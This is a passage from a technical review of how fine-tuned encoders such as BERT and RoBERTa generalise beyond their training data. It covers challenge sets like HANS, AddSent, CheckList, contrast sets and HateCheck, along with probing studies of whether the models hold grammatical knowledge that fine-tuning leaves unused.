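| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 55.3 | 49.6 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 53.3 | 49.5 |

T5's score on ANLI is close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. On ContractNLI, T5 may do worse than a model that always gives the same label. Two other models, prompted without examples, both scored exactly 46.29% on ContractNLI, probably because each gave one label every time.

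Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a smaller model is better when there are plenty of training examples like the data it will be used on, and that prompting a large model is usually better for unfamiliar data, though WANLI is an exception. They also warn that the prompted models may have seen some of the test data in pretraining, which would inflate their scores. A benchmark that selects for difficult shifts will produce large losses by design, so T5's fall of more than 50 points on two of the three sets shows that such losses are possible but is little guide to the loss to expect on a dataset picked at random.

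### Encoders on scientific and clinical text

Some losses in more recent work are very small and others are very large. Sadat and Caragea (2024) built *MSciNLI* from sentence pairs in research papers from four areas of computing and from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Each pair is labelled entailment, reasoning, contrasting or neutral. For the training data, a program used linking phrases to assign the labels, such as "reasoning" when a sentence started with "Therefore", and then deleted the phrases. The test data contain only pairs on which human annotators agreed with the program.

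They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each field separately, adding computational linguistics as a sixth, with equal amounts of training data. The scores are macro F1, the average across labels of a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Compared with training on the test field itself, training on another field lowered the score by an average of 1.5 points, and by 2.9 in the worst of the 30 combinations. Repeated runs of the same combination often varied by a point or more, so many of the individual differences could be noise.

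Lappin's review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (June 2026) cites a loss of about 2% for RoBERTa from this work, alongside BERT's much larger losses in the study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. He concludes that language models, among which he includes BERT, do well on inference within a domain but decline quickly outside it, and so rely on recognising patterns more than on reasoning. RoBERTa's 2% loss is hard to reconcile with a quick decline. Lappin also points to the gap between RoBERTa, at 77.2, and human experts, at an estimated 89.3. But RoBERTa had trained on all five fields in that comparison, so the gap reflects how well it does the task overall, rather than a loss from changing domain.

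Fields within computing are similar to one another, so Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025), in *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, built a test from psychology, engineering and public health, with the same labels and almost the same method. They trained encoders only on computing papers. The table compares their results for models trained on MSciNLI with Sadat and Caragea's scores for the same encoders on computing papers (macro F1 in %).

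| Encoder | Computing papers | Psychology, engineering and public health |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.2 | 67.9 |
| RoBERTa | 77.2 | 75.4 |
| SciBERT | 76.5 | 77.7 |

SciBERT has BERT's design but was pretrained only on scientific text, and its score did not drop. This fits the idea that pretraining broadly on the new kind of text can make up for not fine-tuning on it, although the two test sets may differ in difficulty. Shaik and colleagues also prompted four open language models, and the best reached only 57.2, the reverse of the result on ANLI and ContractNLI. This is probably because the four labels follow their own convention, which the encoders had learned from over 100,000 examples, while the prompted models had to learn it from a short description and at most four examples.

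Accuracy can fall much further on clinical data. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) compares six encoders on data from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. The best was ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, with 72.4% accuracy at telling two classes apart. On a second clinical dataset, BrainLat, adding ten examples raised accuracy by up to 10 points to about 62%, implying roughly 52% without them. With three classes and no added examples, accuracy was 40%, and the model's score for ranking cases was 0.44, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The datasets also differed in their patient groups and mix of classes, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the text.

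## Do the failures appear in tasks other than inference?

PAWS suggests that encoders do no better at recognising paraphrases than at inference, even though the paraphrase data came from elsewhere. The failures on inference may therefore not be due only to the patterns that crowdworkers left in SNLI and MNLI, which make shortcuts unusually easy to learn. Researchers have since built similar tests for reading comprehension, sentiment, duplicate questions and hate speech.

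### A sentence that resembles the question

SQuAD is a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The model has to find the answer, which is always a run of words in the paragraph. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit when the model's answer shares some words with the correct one. Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that models could score well by matching keywords. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they tested this by ending the paragraph with an added sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

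The main method, AddSent, has four steps. A program first changes the meaning of a question by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then picks a fake answer of roughly the same type as the real one, here "Central Park". Next, it uses about 50 rules to combine the altered question and the fake answer into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowdworkers correct the grammar, producing up to five versions, and other workers remove any that are ungrammatical or conflict with the right answer. AddSent tests the model on every remaining version and counts the worst result. A milder variant, AddOneSent, adds one version at random.

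The average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. *QAInfomax* (Yeh and Chen, 2019) reports scores for BERT, which appeared the year after AddSent, alongside those of older models. The table also includes Jia and Liang's results for people.

| Reader | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (2016) | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| QANet (2018) | 83.8 | 45.2 | 55.7 |
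| BERT, smaller version | 88.5 | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

With a random distractor, BERT lost 25 points, BiDAF 30 and people 3. BERT's better scores on the altered paragraphs therefore come mostly from its higher starting point. AddSent exaggerates everyone's losses, because a reader who slips occasionally is likely to slip at least once in five attempts. When people answered wrongly under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four older models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

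*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) gives similar scores for another copy of BERT, 54.0 and 64.8. The larger RoBERTa did considerably better, with about 72 on AddSent and 79 on AddOneSent. (The paper's table lists these two numbers as exact matches and gives lower ones as F1, but exact match can't exceed F1, so the labels are probably reversed.)

Training on such distractors helps, but perhaps only with distractors of the same kind. In *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020), this training raised the smaller RoBERTa's score from 45.3 to 79.4 on one set of altered SQuAD paragraphs, but lowered it by 2.3 points on ordinary ones. Jia and Liang had seen a similar gain with BiDAF, from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers,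 however, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject particular answers, such as "Jeff Dean".

Shuffling words hurts models more in reading comprehension than in inference. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, shuffled the words of every sentence in SQuAD but kept the answer intact. BERT's F1 fell from 88.0 to 26.5. It scored 10.2 with the question deleted, so about a fifth of its advantage over blind guessing survived the shuffling. In Sinha and colleagues' inference experiment, RoBERTa kept more than half of its advantage over chance. People scored only 10.8 on the shuffled SQuAD text, less than BERT, but they could leave an answer blank. Some may have given up, since they scored only 53.2 even when the sentences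 were intact and merely reordered, which seldom hides an answer.

Shinoda and colleagues also trained the models to be unsure about damaged text. This did not make them more robust to distractors or to text from other sources, so overconfidence on such damaged text probably does not cause those failures.

### CheckList: sentiment and duplicate questions

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a practice from software engineering. With their method, CheckList, a tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each:

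- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, much like a small challenge set.
- An invariance test makes a label-preserving edit, such as replacing one city with another, and counts a failure if the prediction changes and its probability shifts by more than 0.1.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should affect the answer in a known way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline, for instance, should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

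The last two types work on unlabelled text, because they compare a model's predictions before and after the edit.

Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 for sentiment and on Quora Question Pairs. On SST-2, BERT reached 92.7% accuracy and RoBERTa 94.8%. Both reached about 91% on Quora Question Pairs. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

| Task | Test | Type | Example | BERT | RoBERTa |
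|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Negated criticism | functionality | "The food is not poor." | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Sentiment | Negation at the end | functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Sentiment | Question answered "no" | functionality | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| Sentiment | New place name | invariance | "Cuba" → "Canada" | 7.6 | 6.4 |
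| Sentiment | Added insult | directional | "You are lame." | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Duplicates | New name in one question | directional | "Donald Trump" → "John Green" | 35.1 | 30.1 |
| Duplicates | Before and after | functionality | eating "before 10pm", "after 10pm" | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| Duplicates | Passive, same meaning | functionality | "Does Anna love Benjamin?", "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | 65.8 | 98.6 |
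| Duplicates | Passive, roles swapped | functionality | "Does Danielle support Alyssa?", "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | 97.4 | 100.0 |

The sentiment models were trained on film reviews, but the change of subject to air travel does not explain their failures. On plain sentences such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary", BERT never failed and RoBERTa failed 0.2% of the time. The problem with negation does not show up on the ordinary test either, since both models correctly classified more than 91% of the SST-2 sentences containing a negation. BERT had trouble mainly when the negation was far from the word it reversed, and RoBERTa had much less trouble.

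In the two passive tests, BERT answered "duplicate" to 34.2% of the pairs with the same meaning and to 97.4% of the pairs with different meanings. For RoBERTa, the figures were 1.4% and 100%. Both models thus got the distinction backwards. The questions name the two people in opposite orders when their meanings match and in the same order when they differ, so the models may have compared the order of the names and ignored the passive. But RoBERTa can't have relied only on name order, because it also called every pair like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" duplicates.

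The larger BERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD, had similar trouble with roles. When given sentences like "Richard bothers Elizabeth" and asked who is bothered, it failed 60.8% of the time. Picking one of the two names at random would fail 50% of the time. When given pairs like "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and asked who is not an actor, it failed every time, answering "Mark" in this example. As with the distractors, its answer came from the sentence that most resembled the question.

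### Contrast sets

Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates, and AddSent searches for the most damaging sentence, so neither shows how a model does on a typical edited example. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples from ten datasets. The edits were not chosen for fooling a model, and most of them change the correct answer. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets all of them right.

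One set comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The passage explains that every US president since John Adams in 1800 has lived in the White House. The original question is "Does the president live in the White House?" (yes), and the experts' edit is "Did George Washington live in the White House?" (no). Suppose a second edit asked whether John Adams lived there (yes). A model that answers "yes" whenever the question's words fit the passage gets the original question right, for 100% on the ordinary test, and one of the two edited questions right, for 50%. Its consistency on this set is zero because it gets the Washington question wrong.

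The table shows results for encoders and for one system built on BERT. The first three rows give accuracy as a percentage, the DROP row gives F1, and the other two give exact-match scores.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Original | Edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | is an argument for or against a claim? | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
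| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | counting and arithmetic on a text | MTMSN, built on BERT | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| ROPES | applying a stated cause to a new case | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | plausible times and durations | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Consistency is not comparable across datasets, because a BoolQ set has almost five edits on average and an IMDb set has one. On IMDb, BERT was right on 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edits, so it must have been right on both versions of at least 78.0% of the reviews. The observed figure is 77.8%, which matches this minimum within rounding, so BERT got both versions wrong on practically no reviews. Since there are only two labels and each edit flips the label, getting exactly one version right means giving the same answer to both, and BERT did this for about 22% of the reviews.

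The edited examples were not much harder for people. Researchers who had not written them scored 94.3% on the original IMDb examples and 93.9% on the edited ones. On ROPES, their score went from 76.0% to 73.0%. Their largest drop, from 95.2 to 88.4, was on Quoref, which tests the ability to track who or what a passage refers to. A model built on another pretrained network, XLNet, fell from 70.5 to 55.4 on the same test.

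### Negated and quoted hate speech

Encoders are also used to detect hateful posts, where the same weaknesses could have practical consequences. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 functional tests with 3,728 short examples. Eighteen tests cover different expressions of hate, and the other 11 cover similar wording that is not hateful, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. The researchers kept only examples whose labels at least four of five annotators agreed with.

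BERT was fine-tuned on two collections of tweets, one by Davidson and colleagues and a larger one by Founta and colleagues. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. The templates cover seven groups, and the examples use one or two of those groups.

| Test | Example | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate immigrants." | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 |
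| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die." | not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Quoted hate | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two Muslims." | not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 |
| Swearing without hate | (a curse aimed at nobody) | not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, so they were not just reacting to swear words. Both had a macro F1 of only about 70 on new tweets from their own collections, so HateCheck does not show a fall from near-human performance as HANS does. Perspective, a commercial moderation service from Google's Jigsaw, did even worse on negated hate, at 3.8%, when Röttger and colleagues tested it in December 2020. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages.

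Newer work still finds that encoders generalise poorly from one hate-speech dataset to another. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), fine-tuned encoders can do well on the dataset they trained on but are consistently less robust on others than fine-tuned large language models, perhaps because they exploit word patterns peculiar to one dataset. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned a version of the language model Qwen3 on 36 combined English datasets. They report large improvements across domains and languages, where specialist encoders often struggle. Specialist encoders train on much less varied data, so the improvement doesn't show that the encoder's design is at fault.

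More detailed labels may not be enough either. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained models on posts in which annotators had marked the role of each phrase, for example "artists" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The models still had difficulty with combinations of expressions unlike those in the training posts.

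### Shared and dataset-specific failures

The two HateCheck models have the same design but different training data, so comparing them helps to separate general weaknesses from those of one dataset. Both fail on negated hate, but probably for partly different reasons. The Davidson model labels 79% of neutral mentions hateful, so the name of a group may be enough to trigger most of its errors. The Founta model gets more than half of the neutral mentions right, so the hostile wording must matter more. On examples that vary only in the group named, the Davidson model is right 35% of the time for women and about 70% for every other group, while the Founta model does worst on disabled people, at 37%. Those errors come from the datasets, as does one of the highest failure rates in CheckList, where BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian" because its training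 data, SST-2, has only positive and negative labels.

Confusion about who did what to whom is much more general, appearing in inference, paraphrase detection, duplicate question detection and reading comprehension, even though the methods used to collect data for these tasks differ considerably. Models also respond to a strong word or a matching phrase when the rest of the text reverses its meaning. This related failure appears in sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and hate speech detection, but less consistently. For example, RoBERTa made no errors on CheckList's pairs of questions that differ by a simple negation, such as how to become "a biased person" and how to become "a person who is not biased", while BERT failed on 18.6% of them.

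## Is grammatical knowledge missing from the encoder, or present and unused?

Encoders confuse who did what to whom in several tasks. Pretraining may never have given them the grammar they need, which *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, by Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), calls the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis. Or they may have the grammar but not apply it, because the labelled examples in fine-tuning did little to encourage this. The paper calls this second explanation the Missed Connection Hypothesis. Both could be true, each for different constructions.

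When McCoy and colleagues introduced HANS, they already thought that much of BERT's failure came from not using grammatical knowledge it had. They cited Goldberg (2019), in which the same version of BERT did well at making verbs agree with their subjects, a task that requires distinguishing the subject from the object at least some of the time. Yet BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 0% on the HANS examples that swap subject and object. McCoy and colleagues thought fine-tuning was unlikely to have erased the distinction, since MNLI is so much smaller than the pretraining text.

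### What a few added examples should do

Suppose someone adds to MNLI a few hundred pairs in which the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, all labelled as not entailed. If BERT's vectors already encode subjects and objects, fine-tuning only has to connect that information to the label, so a few hundred pairs might be enough. Accuracy should also rise on other constructions, such as relative clauses, because the same information shows who did what.

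If the information is missing, BERT has to learn each construction from scratch. It should then need many more examples, and learning about simple swaps should help little with other constructions.

However, BERT might improve on other constructions only because it becomes less likely to answer "entailment" when two sentences share all their words. This would raise its score on every non-entailed construction in HANS but lower it on the entailed ones.

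### Four hundred swapped sentences

Min and colleagues transformed subject-verb-object sentences from MNLI in two ways. Inversion turned "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", which the original does not entail. Passivisation produced "16 El Grecos are contained by the small collection", which the original entails, and "This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos", which it does not. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such examples to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT on the combined data, repeating each experiment at least five times. The baseline was the average of 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI alone.

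The best results came from pairing each sentence with its own inverted version. Accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 28% to 71% with 405 added examples, about 0.1% of MNLI's training set, and to 73% with 1,215. On plain subject-object swaps, it rose from 19% to 53% with 101 examples and to 100% with 405. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%, even though some added sentences were absurd ("A lot of noise made the carriage") and some labels were doubtful, as with verbs like "meet". Pairs of randomly shuffled sentences with random labels gave no reliable improvement.

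The table shows how the 1,215 inversions affected other constructions, in per cent. Separation is the share of entailed pairs that BERT labels "entailment" minus the share of non-entailed pairs that it also labels "entailment". It would be 100 points for a perfect model and 0 for one that can't tell the two kinds of pair apart.

| HANS pairs | Entailed, correct | Not entailed, correct | Separation |
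|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: prepositional phrases | 100 → 86 | 41 → 89 | 41 → 75 |
| Overlap: relative clauses | 99 → 89 | 33 → 83 | 32 → 72 |
| Overlap: conjunctions | 83 → 66 | 45 → 81 | 28 → 47 |
| Overlap: passives | 100 → 67 | 1 → 13 | 1 → −20 |
| All subsequence pairs | 99 → 85 | 5 → 23 | 4 → 8 |
| All constituent pairs | 99 → 97 | 13 → 18 | 12 → 15 |

BERT became less likely to answer "entailment", but this explains only part of the improvement on prepositional phrases and relative clauses, where separation also rose by 34 and 40 points. These results support the Missed Connection Hypothesis. On the subsequence pairs, by contrast, BERT gained 18 points on the non-entailed pairs and lost 14 on the entailed ones, so most of the apparent progress came from answering "entailment" less often. One subsequence construction improved much more than the rest, with accuracy rising from 2% to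 50% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary".

After the training, BERT did worse on passives overall. It accepted 87% of the invalid conversions from passive to active and only 67% of the valid ones. In the added examples, the subject and object swapped places and the label was always "not entailed". A valid conversion from passive to active also swaps the nouns, but the pair is entailed. A model that had learned to compare noun order would therefore get passives backwards, as the models for duplicate questions did in CheckList. But BERT can't have relied on noun order alone, because it correctly rejected 83% of the relative-clause pairs, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists", where "banker" comes before "tourists" in both sentences.

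Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretrained representations may not capture passives adequately. Even with 1,215 passive training examples, BERT scored only 1% on HANS's non-entailed passives. The researchers also suggest that BERT may have learned to use word order only in sentences containing "by", which would explain why passive examples helped so little with active sentences. This would not explain the 1% score, because the passives in HANS also contain "by".

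### Training on sentences like those in HANS

BERT can learn to get the passives right with enough similar training examples. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples to MNLI, built from the same 30 patterns as HANS but containing none of its pairs. BERT then scored 100%, after rounding, on all six parts of HANS. Its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the additions. ESIM did equally well on HANS, but Decomposable Attention reached only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, since it ignores word order.

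A model could reach such a score without any grasp of grammar by memorising which label goes with each pattern. McCoy and colleagues therefore left six of the 30 patterns out of the added data and tested the models on those six, repeating this five times with different patterns. For the constructions in the next table, they withheld the entailed and non-entailed patterns together. The figures are BERT's accuracy in per cent.

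| Withheld construction | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, overlap pairs | 100 | 97 |
| Relative clauses, overlap pairs | 100 | 84 |
| Adverbs: "certainly" or "probably" | 96 | 84 |
| Verbs: "remembered that" or "said that" | 43 | 98 |
| Clause after "because" or "unless" | 3 | 100 |
| Main clause beside "although" or "unless" | 97 | 17 |

The adverbs are good evidence for a missed connection. Without the added examples, BERT accepted 92% of the pairs with adverbs like "probably", and none of those examples showed it how "certainly" differs from "probably". The added examples seem to have made BERT use a distinction it had already learned elsewhere. The 100% for clauses after words like "unless" doesn't show a similar distinction, because BERT also rejected nearly all the clauses after "because".

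McCoy and colleagues withheld the two passive patterns from the added data one at a time. When the data included only non-entailed passives, BERT got 0% of the entailed ones right, although it had got all of them right before. When the data included only entailed passives, it got 0% of the non-entailed ones right. It had apparently learned that a passive premise always goes with one label. The added examples had therefore replaced one shortcut with another, and these zero scores do not show that BERT cannot represent the passive.

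Training on all 30 patterns also helped BERT with the comparisons that Dasgupta and colleagues had built for InferSent. Its accuracy on reordered, non-entailed comparisons rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues attributed the smaller gain to the short sentences in HANS. If so, what BERT learned was still tied to superficial features of the examples. Accuracy on the entailed comparisons stayed at 100%, but this is a weak check because each of those comparisons pairs a sentence with itself.

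### Inoculation by fine-tuning

The same approach can help diagnose a failure on any challenge set. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took models already trained on an ordinary dataset, trained them further on up to 1,000 challenge examples, and then tested them on new examples of both kinds. They used four older models, including ESIM and Decomposable Attention, but not BERT. They distinguish three outcomes, each illustrated here with one of Naik and colleagues' stress tests.

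| Stress test | Accuracy on the stress test | Accuracy on MNLI | Proposed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" added | recovers almost fully | stays high | the training data lacked variety |
| Misspelled word | barely improves | stays high | the model has a weakness |
| Reasoning about quantities | recovers fully | falls substantially | the two datasets conflict |

ESIM needed only 100 examples with "and true is true" to close more than 90% of the gap between its scores on the two tests. Even a version of ESIM that also processed each word letter by letter hardly improved with misspelled examples, so the problem was not simply that misspelled words were missing from its vocabulary.

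ESIM closed the whole gap on the quantities test after 100 examples, which is too few for it to have learned arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three rules solve 82% of that test. The rules predict "neutral" if the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", "entailment" if only the premise does, and "contradiction" if neither does. ESIM could have learned rules like these, which would cause errors on MNLI.

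The diagnoses are less certain than the table suggests. A model can recover on "and true is true" by learning to ignore that phrase, and the model that Naik and colleagues retrained on one such phrase did poorly on a different one. If a model does not improve, that shows only that 1,000 examples were too few. The method also needs a balanced set of labels, because a model given only contradictions would learn to answer "contradiction" every time.

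By this reasoning, BERT's errors on plain subject-object swaps would reflect a gap in MNLI, because 405 examples fixed them without hurting performance elsewhere. The experiment with 30,000 examples shows that BERT can learn the HANS patterns, although the experiment with 1,215 examples, taken alone, would suggest that its errors on passives reflect a weakness of the model.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

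These experiments give only indirect evidence of what BERT contains, because they measure its behaviour. Merchant and colleagues examined its vectors directly, comparing BERT before and after fine-tuning. They trained probes to predict grammatical labels from the vectors of the relevant words. As controls, they trained the same probes on BERT's input vectors, which carry no information about context, and on vectors from a BERT with random weights. The scores below are F1, in per cent.

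| What the probe predicts | Pretrained BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | Input vectors only | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 88.5 | 83.9 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | 82.2 | 84.4 | 60.2 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical relation, such as subject | 95.5 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Semantic role, such as agent | 92.9 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 79.3 | 77.8 |

In the controls, a probe could score nearly 80% on relations and roles without BERT's trained layers. Only the part of the score above that baseline can be credited to those layers, and fine-tuning on MNLI hardly reduced it. Scores fell by 0.5 points on relations and 0.4 on roles, which is less than the usual variation of about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs. The failure on HANS therefore can't be explained by BERT having lost grammatical knowledge during fine-tuning.

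Merchant and colleagues also used a probe that looks for the whole structure of a sentence. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, so the distance between two words can be measured in links. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two words, the probe learns a table of weights $B$ such that

$$d(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

comes as close as possible to that distance. Fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD lowered the accuracy of the reconstructed trees slightly, mainly in the last layer, but the predicted distances still correlated with the true ones almost as well as before.

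To see where fine-tuning had changed BERT, the researchers took 5,000 tokens, calculated how similar their vectors were to one another before and after fine-tuning, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the tokens had kept their arrangement. On Wikipedia sentences, the correlation for the model fine-tuned on MNLI was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. Freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning did little harm to MNLI accuracy until the frozen part reached the last two layers. According to the paper's text, a BERT cut down to its first three layers did about as well as the full model, although the graph's caption suggests that it takes about six.

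Most MNLI examples therefore seem to need only shallow processing, which fits the view that fine-tuning on MNLI does little to train a model to use its grammatical knowledge. Fine-tuning can change BERT more deeply when the task requires it. When Merchant and colleagues trained BERT to produce parse trees, the changes began around the fourth or fifth layer, and BERT's score on phrase types rose by more than four points.

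Fine-tuning on MNLI changed BERT's vectors more on unseen MNLI pairs than on Wikipedia sentences. Merchant and colleagues conclude that the effect of fine-tuning is partly specific to the training domain and see room for better generalisation. But their comparison doesn't measure accuracy, and BERT's accuracy is only about a point lower on MNLI genres it was not fine-tuned on. The smaller change on Wikipedia may also be harmless.

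Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found a related effect within single datasets. They treated the examples with each label as a cluster of points and compared the distances between clusters in the training and test data. When a four-layer BERT was fine-tuned to label grammatical relations, the correlation between the two sets of distances fell from 0.93 to 0.78. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.44, was on a task about the functions of prepositions, the only case they found in which fine-tuning lowered accuracy (from 86.3% to 85.1%).

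### Why readable information may go unused

A probe has its own weights and its own training, so it can pick up information that the rest of the model passes over. As a simplified example, suppose one number in BERT's final vector, $o$, is high when the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, and another, $r$, is high when the same people play the same roles in both sentences. The layer that fine-tuning adds might compute a score for entailment such as

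$$a\,o + b\,r.$$

On MNLI, $o$ alone gives the right answer for most pairs with full overlap, so training may leave $b$ close to zero. A probe trained to detect matching roles would put all its weight on $r$ and succeed. Changing $r$ would then change the probe's answer but not BERT's label.

Even this example assumes more than the probes have shown. Merchant and colleagues' probes test the vectors of individual words, but BERT predicts the label from the vector of the classification marker. BERT could encode who did what in each sentence without comparing the two sentences or passing the result to the marker. It would then have the grammatical knowledge but lack a step needed for inference. The success with 405 inversions suggests that BERT can learn that step quickly for plain active sentences.

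Researchers also dispute whether probes measure the right thing. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) notes that the usual way of probing has drawn extensive criticism. *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) describes causal probing, which alters an encoded feature instead of only detecting it. If the model's answers change as a result, the model was using the feature.

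### How stable is the structure that probes find?

The grammar in BERT's vectors may also be less dependable than its probing scores suggest. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) replaced up to three words per sentence with WordNet synonyms, choosing versions that changed the parse tree as little as possible. For example, "I loved the atmosphere here and the food is good" became "I loved the aura here and the nutrient is good". They checked whether probes could still recover the tree, its root, its depth and the parts of speech, and recorded the largest drop in performance among several altered versions of each sentence.

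The probes did much worse on the altered sentences, sometimes about as badly as random guessing. La Malfa and colleagues report that BERT was as fragile as Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. If so, the way BERT represents a sentence's structure depends partly on the words in it, and a model could fail on unusual sentences even if fine-tuning had trained it to use grammar to predict the label.

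The effect may be smaller than it looks. Some substitutions damage the grammar, as when "Drs. Ali work wonders" becomes "Drs. Ali oeuvre wonders", and recording only the largest drop favours such cases. The probes may also account for part of the drop, because they were applied to vectors for sentences unlike those in their training data.

### Ease of extraction and evidence in the data

Information can be present in a model's vectors and still be harder to extract than a shortcut. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether two factors predict which features a fine-tuned model uses: how easily a probe can extract the feature after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it, measured by how often it occurs with the label. They found that both matter, and that a model needs stronger evidence before it relies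 on a feature that is hard to extract.

On this view, grammatical knowledge is easier or harder to extract rather than simply present or missing, which fits the results on HANS fairly well. A few hundred inversions would be enough to teach BERT to use subjects and objects if these are easy to extract from active sentences. If the roles in a passive are harder to extract, BERT would need more examples, and until it had them it would tend to rely on an easier cue, such as noun order or the presence of a passive.

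*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) offers a theory of this kind of trade-off, in which a network prefers whichever rule gives the shortest total description of the training data. In simplified form, a rule costs $K$ bits to state and leaves an average of $e$ bits per example to correct its errors, so its total cost on $N$ examples is $K + Ne$. The real rule becomes cheaper than the shortcut when

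$$N > \frac{K_{\text{real}} - K_{\text{shortcut}}}{e_{\text{shortcut}} - e_{\text{real}}}.$$

In the paper's experiments with images of digits, the feature a network relies on depends on the amount of data, which broadly agrees with the theory. But real networks move gradually from one feature to another, while the theory compares rules based on entirely separate features.

If the same reasoning holds for encoders, MNLI is a poor dataset for learning the real rule despite its size. So few of its training pairs contradict the overlap shortcut that the difference in errors, in the denominator, is tiny and the required $N$ is very large. Pretraining can lower $N$ by making grammar easier to use, and adding inversions lowers it by making the shortcut wrong more often.

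## Can training remove the shortcuts?

Training BERT on sentences like those in HANS brings its HANS score close to 100%, but whoever writes the sentences has to know what the test looks like. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) addresses a harder problem, in which researchers know roughly which shortcut a model will take but have no examples built to defeat it. Its method and several related ones keep the training pairs as they are and change how much the model learns from each.

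### Training alongside a model of the shortcut

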